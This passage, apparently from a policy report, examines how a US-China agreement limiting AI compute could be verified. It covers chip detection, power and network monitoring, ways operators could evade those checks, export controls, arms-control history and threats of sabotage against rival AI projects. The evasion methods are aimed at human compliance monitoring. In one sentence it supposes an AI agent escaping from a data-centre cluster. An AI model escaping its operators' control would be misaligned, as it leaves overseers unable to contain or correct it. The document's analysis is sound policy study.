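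None of this finds undeclared chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that a site with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. Satellites can already photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but they are much worse at telling an AI site from the world's tens of thousands of other data centres. A state could therefore hide its chips in an ordinary data centre or spread them over several. To make this harder, the draft treaty would keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects.

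The search for hidden sites is probably the weakest part of the scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares it with preventing escape from the control regime and preventing the uncontrolled acquisition of chips. Of the three, detecting hidden capacity is the first to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

### Checking what the chips did without reading the code

An inspector who could read all the code on a machine would need very little new technology. Scher and Thiergart say more generally that greater access can often substitute for methods that are not ready. But neither government is likely to open its best models to the other, so most of the research looks for ways to answer one question about a chip's work without revealing anything else.

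One method is to repeat small parts of a training run. The operator keeps a detailed record of the run, including copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose short segments at random, run them again on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. If 5% of the segments are false, checking 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 60 gives a 95% chance. The trusted cluster would report only whether the results matched, so the weights would stay private. But American and Chinese engineers would first have to build a cluster that both governments trusted with their most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for this method.

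An operator could hide a run even if the record is accurate. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that would otherwise need 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who falsely claimed to be repeating calculations could divert a third of the chips' work to something else.

Limiting the connections between chips requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange huge updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, for example, 128, but allow each group only a slow link to the outside. As an invented example, suppose each update for a very large model is two terabytes. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, which is enough for a great deal of text, sending one update would take about 23 days.

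Scher and Thiergart think such limits could be ready within a year, because they need only networking equipment, inspectors and cameras. But the limits would obstruct some permitted work, such as generating video, and a violator might get around them by exchanging training updates rarely or compressing them heavily.

Electricity use is a rougher indicator because climate simulations and financial models, like large training runs, draw a lot of power for long periods. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

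Research that autumn was more encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chip can detect synchronous training, in which chips work in unison, even when an operator hides it inside a job declared as answering users. The detector weakened only when the real work in each step was varied. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that used electrical current to tell training from other work, with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen before. Another, which used readings from the chips, reached 98% across nine types of chip.

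The study of supply current also examines an idea from Scher and Thiergart. An inspector with temporary access to the code watches a permitted job once and records its electrical signature, then checks only that the signature stays the same. The researchers identified several ways to evade this, including running a training process alongside the declared job, using spare capacity. A detector that works well when operators cooperate could do much worse against engineers whose government pays them to evade it.

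Secure hardware could protect the weights during such checks. Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, is meant to keep data encrypted except when an approved program uses it. Two governments could agree on a test program, let it examine a secret model and receive only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could hack current versions, and China would have little reason to trust a security feature designed by an American company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about protecting weights on existing hardware, but accepts that full governance functions inside the chip are not yet available for most of that hardware.

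A separate device might avoid the argument over whose chips to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The gateway could supply evidence about known clusters but would not help find hidden ones. As far as public reports show, no two rival governments have tried any of these methods together in a working data centre.

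### When a reading looks wrong

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 clusters, one of which has a cheating operator, with a test that is right 97% of the time for both honest and dishonest operators. They should expect about 30 false alarms and one real alarm, so each alarm has about a 3% chance of being real. A government that treated every alarm as a breach would soon destroy the agreement.

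Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious site. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks there, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. For example, if a meter in Guizhou showed a pattern that looked like training, the operator might say it had installed new software. Inspectors could ask it to run the same job again while they watched the meter, and they would need to see the code only if the pattern did not reappear. Each step would need a deadline, because a violator could use the questions to stall.

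A state's refusal to cooperate is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could presume that the state is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would have been wrong about Iraq, which no longer had the weapons it was suspected of hiding. It would be safer to let a state refuse one kind of access if it offers another that lets inspectors check the same thing. For example, an operator that won't show its code might agree to switch off the whole building, which inspectors can confirm by checking the building's power supply.

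Inspectors could also find a real violation without knowing who was responsible. A company might have broken the rule without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have deceived the data centre's owner. Baker and colleagues would require both owners and governments to report violations they could reasonably have detected, and failure to report would count against them.

### What several checks achieve together

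Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each could in principle confirm all four claims about a country's compute, but some would need years of development first.

| Layer | What it could detect | How it might fail | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration | A hidden flaw, or a stolen key | Early versions exist; stronger ones need years |
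| Network taps | Undeclared traffic between chips | Tampering, or traffic disguised as permitted work | Designs that need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Work that leaves an unexpected physical trace | Disguised training, or jobs too small to measure | Promising tests in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | A small, loyal or frightened staff | Usable now |
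| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Good secrecy, or evidence an agency can't share | In use now |

Suppose three layers each catch 40% of violations. If they work independently, the chance that a violation gets past all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they catch about 78%.

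They will catch less if one failure can defeat all of them. A government might, for instance, secretly control the contractor that installs the network taps, maintains the sensors and supplies the inspectors' computers. Let *s* be the chance of such a shared failure. If each layer still catches 40% of violations overall, it must catch 0.4/(1 − *s*) of them when the shared failure does not occur. The three layers then have a combined detection rate of:

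(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − 0.4/(1 − *s*))^3]

The next table compares this rate with the thresholds at which a state would keep its word in the earlier example. The threshold was 43% for a state facing a well-prepared rival it didn't fear, 60% if the rival was poorly prepared, and 64% if the rival was well prepared and its preparations frightened the state.

| Chance of a shared failure | Combined detection | Enough for 43%? | Enough for 60%? | Enough for 64%? |
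|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 58% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 40% | No | No | No |

Three mediocre checks can therefore be enough, but only if they fail for different reasons. Combining a power meter, a whistleblower programme and a satellite would be better than buying three sensors from the same supplier.

These figures also assume that the violator has to face all three checks, but in practice it would choose the easiest route. If inspectors catch 78% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the violator would build a hidden site, and the agreement's real detection rate would be about 30%. Adding another sensor at the declared sites would not raise that rate. A 30% rate would deter a state only if its rival's readiness had also made cheating much less profitable, as in the earlier variation where the threshold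 fell to 27%.

### Why a compute ceiling weakens with time

A ceiling fixes the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, the model that took 32,000 chips at the start would need 16,000 after one year and 8,000 after two. A patient violator could also train for a year instead of 90 days, which would reduce the 8,000 to about 2,000, far below the 10,000 that intelligence services could probably find. At mid-2025 prices, when 16 H100s cost about $500,000, the 2,000 chips would cost around $60 million, a small sum for a state.

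A violator could also divide 2,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings, because advances in distributed training allow widely separated data centres to train the same model. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may eventually have to monitor sites with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, which would make inspections far more intrusive. Their estimates concern a model's initial training, but developers can make a finished model more dangerous with further training, or by giving it more compute when it runs, without exceeding a limit on initial training.

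Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up with better algorithms, but they would soon be inspecting universities and small companies. They could instead restrict the research that produces those algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, some for known laboratories and others for secret projects. Checking research would be harder than counting chips, because a researcher can carry an algorithm in her head.

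Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently prevent a fixed capability from spreading. It could still give governments time to study the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others catch up. That time would be valuable, but a compute ceiling would then be a temporary measure that the two governments would have to keep renegotiating.

### Human control over military decisions

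The promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be much harder to check than a compute ceiling. A large training run needs thousands of chips and months of electricity, but software that selects a target could run on a single chip inside a drone. Even if an inspector confirmed that the drone waited for an officer's approval before each strike, an engineer could change that setting the next day without the inspector knowing.

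Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but the armed forces would write those records. A log can show that an officer approved a strike, but not that the officer controlled it. To learn more, inspectors would need to see the targeting software, the communications links and the logs of real operations. A rival with that information could learn how to jam or deceive the weapons, so the trade-off between transparency and security would be extremely severe.

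The promise would also matter most in wartime, when no inspectors would be present. In peacetime, officers could show each other their procedures or exchange training manuals. This might reveal how each side intended to fight, but not what its commanders would do once the enemy had cut their communications and they had to choose between using an autonomous weapon and using no weapon at all.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

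Governments have previously relied on an arms control promise they could not check. In April 1972, at the height of détente, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by signing, because Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969.

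The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that did legitimate medical work but also developed diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

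Western governments had suspicions but did not understand the scale of Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed more than years of satellite photographs had, but only some 16 years after the network began. Human sources in AI laboratories would also have limits, since a law protecting whistleblowers would do little good in a country where staff expected prison for using it.

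The lack of inspections hid American compliance as well as Soviet cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed for years that the United States was secretly running its own programme. Inspections might have corrected this belief, though Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a treaty that included them. Western governments would then at least have known that they had no agreement to rely on.

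AI training is easier to detect than germ warfare research in one respect, because a large data centre needs far more space and electricity than a laboratory. That advantage will shrink as training needs fewer chips. Civilian work could hide either activity in much the same way, since a data centre can switch between commercial work and forbidden training.

After the Cold War, American, British and Russian officials visited some of one another's biological sites, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed and the visits ended in the 1990s. Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would do little to deter cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

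## Chip export controls as pressure and as protection

The weaker the inspections, the more an agreement depends on each side's ability to punish cheating. Washington's main means of pressure on China is its control over advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design. Officials and analysts have defended export controls on these chips for three different purposes, and a control that serves one well may be useless for another.

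### Denial, lead and trade

A government that pursues denial tries to keep a capability from its rival permanently. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the first big controls, issued in October 2022, as an attempt to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries". The November 2026 rule has a similar aim. It will "undermine the ability" of companies from China and other listed countries to train advanced models on American chips, according to wording quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

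A government that wants a lead accepts that its rival will reach the same capabilities later. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) defended that year's tightening of export controls as essential to keeping an American edge in the chips that train the most powerful systems. A lead can also allow time for caution. A country nine months ahead can stop for six months to examine a dangerous model and still be in front. But this helps safety only if the government is willing to give up some of the lead, and Trump and Bessent have both talked about the lead as something to keep.

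A government can also give up a control in return for a concession. Suppose a chip control is worth 5 to Washington while it lasts, and its removal is worth 8 to Beijing. Suppose also that inspections of Chinese data centres are worth 7 to Washington and are a loss of 4 to Beijing. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows when a swap is possible.

| Case | Washington's gain if it keeps its word | Beijing's expected gain |
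|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 2 | 4 |
| The control denies China something decisive, so it is worth 10 to Washington | −3 | 4 |
| Beijing sees only a 40% chance that Washington will really lift the control | 2 | −0.8 |
| Beijing no longer wants the chips | 2 | −4 |

A government can use export controls both to win concessions from another country and to deny it chips, but it can't use the same control for both. If it plans to lift a control in exchange for concessions, it must be able to do so, and the other side must believe that it can. A control meant to deny chips must not be removable, because one president could then undo years of work by allowing sales.

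China's own export rules separate pressure from protection fairly clearly. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes the two clauses of China's December 2024 notice. One bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users, and China has never suspended it. The other generally bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and China has suspended it twice as part of its trade truce with Washington.

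### The November 2026 rule

Press reports give different dates for the rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it in stages. Its press release is dated 15 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on the 19th. The rule took effect that day, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change it.

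The rule closes a gap that had been growing for years. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve customers in China.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from certain listed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The list covers Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

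Officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A total score of 12 million therefore equals about 758 H100s, usually rounded to 750. The H200 gets the same score because it differs from the H100 mainly in its memory.

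That is a low limit. At 40% of full speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which 32,000 of them could perform in 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. So the new rule covers companies that rent chips to run a mid-sized model for their customers, as well as those that train frontier models.

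BIS anticipated ways around the rule. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting 1,000 chips between two linked sites, because the limit applies to both together. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips to serve a local bank needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese developer. The rule also covers a customer in an unlisted country if it trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

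For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS went further and required a licence for the chips whatever their use, because it sees a higher risk that chips there will be diverted to prohibited users. American-owned buyers are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the product, its performance, the quantity and the destination (National Law Review, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can import without one.

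BIS will judge applications for renting chips case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China. The rule on renting is formally softer than the ban on selling, and officials could start using it as a bargaining tool just by granting licences.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented compute, and that Congress has not passed the bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief in favour of the bill, also finds that existing controls do not clearly cover rented chips. If a court struck the rule down, Washington would lose the control without getting anything in return.

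### The chips China would not take

Long before BIS restricted rentals, Trump allowed some sales. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications for it case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States, a third party in the US had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country. None of the conditions required Chinese developers to do anything about safety.

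The conditions fit a policy of keeping America ahead of China. The cap ties China's supply to America's, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump has also spoken of selling China Blackwell chips, the generation in between, in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

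Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held up the deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. Beijing required most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several big internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

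Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter to 25 October. That seems too low to cover the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would work out at $4,000 each. An H100 cost around $31,000 in mid-2025, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips. Either Nvidia did not book most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

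On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Six days after the announcement, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump had lobbied for him. Huang is a leading advocate of sales to China, so the halt may not last.

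The H200 has therefore been disappointing as something to trade. Trump loosened an export control on the chip, but Beijing behaved as though it hardly wanted access to it, which is close to the case in the last row of the table.

Selling chips to China is a risky concession because the seller can't take it back. An H200 chip in Guizhou will run for years whatever China does next. Rented access is better to bargain with because Washington can withdraw it. It could order a data centre in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer within days, and the customer would keep any model it had already trained but lose the compute for the next one. Washington instead loosened sales first and then tightened rentals, without offering to license them in return for anything.

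### China's counter-pressure

Beijing restricted the H200 chip to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, even though those companies need more computing power than they can get. James describes Chinese-made chips coming to dominate the domestic market. If this continues, Washington will have less and less to offer China or threaten it with.

China can also withhold materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to the US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025 it put export controls on seven rare earths, and in October it widened them. The controls helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. After Trump and Xi reached their truce, China suspended the October measures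 but kept the April ones.

On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures against the chip rule, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January. Beijing passed up an easy way to retaliate by doing so. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements stay in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China had many options and was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

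The deadlines leave some room for bargaining. China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls expires on 10 January, along with the trade truce, and its pause on the minerals ban expires on 27 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. China will therefore have to decide twice whether to renew its concessions before that part of the American rule takes full effect.

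Companies may also be caught between the two governments. China's Decree No. 835, of April 2026, allows the authorities to act against anyone who helps carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers improper, which can include American export controls, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026). In principle, a Singaporean data centre that dropped a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS could face penalties in China. The known uses of the decree so far concern European Union investigations, not chips.

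### How far the controls slow Chinese developers

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Smuggling would supply another 7%. If Washington stopped both completely, China would have about 60% of the compute it would otherwise have.

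The length of the delay depends on how fast the supply grows. If it doubles every *T* years and a share *s* of it remains, the delay is *T* × log2(1/*s*). Assuming for illustration that *T* is one year, China would reach any given level of compute about nine months late if *s* is 0.6. If enforcement stopped only half of the renting and smuggling, the delay would be about four months.

These are delays in computing power. Capability may fall behind by less, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. American officials have also misjudged Chinese workarounds. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres.

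The new rule also covers chip production, leaving foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer falls outside the controls. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers. If the suspension lasts, it could slow production of the domestic chips Beijing is relying on.

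The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which suggests Chinese demand abroad is very large. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, the compute that Chinese developers lose will go to those customers, quite possibly the developers' American competitors.

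China's import restrictions make it hard to isolate the effect of American export controls. Six hundred thousand H200s would be enough for about eighteen simultaneous training runs of 32,000 chips each, but Beijing left them in storage. If Chinese developers fall behind in 2027, those restrictions will be part of the reason.

### NATO's Double-Track Decision

The clearest case of pressure combined with an offer began twelve years after the Harmel Report. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. It could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States, and American forces had no comparable land-based missile in Europe. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, feared that Moscow could threaten Europe separately from the United States, because an American president might hesitate to respond with missiles based at home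 if that meant losing American cities.

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided that the United States would station new missiles in Europe and offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The United States would deploy 572 missiles from late 1983: 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. NATO would review how many it needed in light of the talks' results. The delay was partly unavoidable because the missiles weren't ready in 1979, but it also gave the Soviet Union four years to negotiate before any arrived.

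Moscow refused to talk unless NATO withdrew the decision, then dropped that condition in the summer of 1980. Formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. Reagan offered to cancel all 572 planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Critics suspected that some of his officials had chosen this "zero option" because Moscow was bound to reject giving up hundreds of existing missiles to stop planned ones.

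In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva and worked out a compromise of their own. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe and the United States would give up the Pershing II, but both governments turned it down.

Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn, London and other cities. Soviet leaders had good reason to hope that the protests would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. But the West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow then moved more of its own nuclear missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

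Talks resumed in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal, but Gorbachev insisted on linking it to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. In February 1987 he dropped the link. On 8 December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

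### Whether the missiles or Gorbachev produced the treaty

Those who credit the deployment can point to Moscow's earlier offer. In December 1982 the Soviet Union proposed cutting its missiles in Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had, if the United States deployed none. It had little reason to go to zero while the Americans had no similar missiles to destroy in return. The Pershing II, which could hit Soviet territory within about ten minutes of launch, gave it a reason. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that this was like a gun to the head, and condemned his predecessors' decision to deploy the SS-20. Moscow agreed to return to the talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev came to power.

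But Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had faced the same missiles and conceded nothing of substance. For nearly sixteen months, the Soviet Union responded to the deployment with more missiles of its own, and no negotiations took place. The deployment may also have been dangerous. In November 1983 some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously the leadership took this. In Jervis's terms, the early results look more like a spiral than successful deterrence.

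Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, and he had come to think that the Soviet Union could not be safe while the West was afraid of it. He agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit inspectors. A year after the treaty, he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking NATO for anything in return, so he might have reduced the SS-20s even if the United States had never deployed the Pershings.

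His change of policy better explains the timing, but the deployment better explains the terms, because NATO could hardly have obtained a complete ban on both sides with inspections if it had no missiles of its own to give up. It might have had to settle for a unilateral Soviet cut that a later leader could reverse. But pressure had already failed for over three years without a willing partner, so NATO's main achievement was to keep the offer open until somebody in Moscow wanted it.

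The November rule resembles only the missile half of NATO's 1979 decision. NATO's ministers also announced what might make the missiles unnecessary, but BIS has not named anything China could do to have the rule lifted. Washington could add such an offer fairly easily. For example, it could license rented compute for Chinese developers that report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models, and withdraw the licences from any that stop.

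Beijing might still decline, as it did with the H200 chip. The SS-20 and the Pershing II were also both missiles, so each government could roughly judge what it would get in a trade. There is no agreed way to compare the value of chips with the value of safety tests.

### Whether controls spoil safety talks

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule by accusing Washington of departing from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and an attempt to apply American law abroad (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). These complaints rest on the argument that a government can't expect cooperation on AI safety while trying to hold back the other side's AI.

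An American official could reply that neither government's published description of the AI dialogue contains a promise about chips, and that China still refuses to sell dual-use goods to the American military. More importantly, China kept talking. In August 2026 it responded to an earlier series of American restrictions with countermeasures that included tighter export controls on drones (China Daily, *China hits back at US with countermeasures*, 2026), but the September summit still went ahead. In Shenzhen, Xi pledged more cooperation on AI on the day the chip rule took effect.

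This may show patience with Trump more than tolerance of controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration and regards Trump as its best option. Xi also wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027. China might have cancelled if it had less to gain from good relations.

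Some Americans argue the opposite, that controls give China more reason to negotiate by leaving it short of chips. The record gives this little support. The Geneva talks of 2024 took place while Washington was tightening controls and led to no second round, whereas China agreed to the present dialogue in May 2026, when Washington was mostly loosening them. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since they occurred under different presidents.

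Controls could do more harm later, if the talks turn to verification. A ceiling on training would require China to declare its AI chips, and some of those chips are smuggled, so China would in effect be admitting to the smuggling and disclosing where the chips are. Rented chips create a similar problem for incident reports. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a cluster in Malaysia, Washington would learn from an honest warning which data centre to investigate. BIS has made this worse by maintaining that its 2023 rule already barred some of these rental arrangements, so companies may also fear penalties for past conduct.

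An amnesty for declared chips would remove much of that fear. It would also reward smugglers, and members of Congress who want tighter controls would probably object.

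## Threats to disable a rival's AI project

Chip controls can slow a rival down, but a government that expected its rival to gain overwhelming power within months might want to stop the project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would try to do so. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state would bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

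They define superintelligence as AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work, a much stricter definition than the Trump administration's. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. A state would start with the mildest step and escalate only if the rival carried on, giving the rival several chances to back down.

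Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates two claims in this proposal. One is a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anybody recommends it. The other is advice to governments to make the standoff as steady as they can. A reader could accept the prediction and still think the advice is terrible. Both claims need four premises:

- rival governments would see a dominant AI as a threat to their survival;
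- they could tell in time that a project was close to producing one;
- they could disable the project;
- they could do so without starting a war.

### Would a rival feel that its survival was at stake?

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia, because Russia, like America's allies, would still be in danger if the Americans lost control of it.

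They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one country could get that far ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could overcome.

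Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive more slowly, in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and that people will need years to test its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. If so, no single moment would offer absolute dominance. He may be underestimating how quickly AI could improve itself, but even a very capable AI would need physical materials to build weapons.

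The premise is about what governments believe, and the evidence favours Mazarr for now. He reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to attack anyone over it.

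### Would it notice in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress, which is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. Outsiders would have to learn both which model a data centre is training and whether its engineers have handed their research over to AI.

Even a project's own engineers may not know how close they are to building a dangerous model. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. And a model built to write ordinary software is likely to be better at AI research too,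 so a spy could learn the project's purpose and still not realize that it is dangerous.

Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the forbidden act in steps too small to justify a response. If AI did half of a laboratory's research this year, 80% next year and 95% the year after, it would be hard to name the day on which a rival should have attacked. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become so important in building AI.

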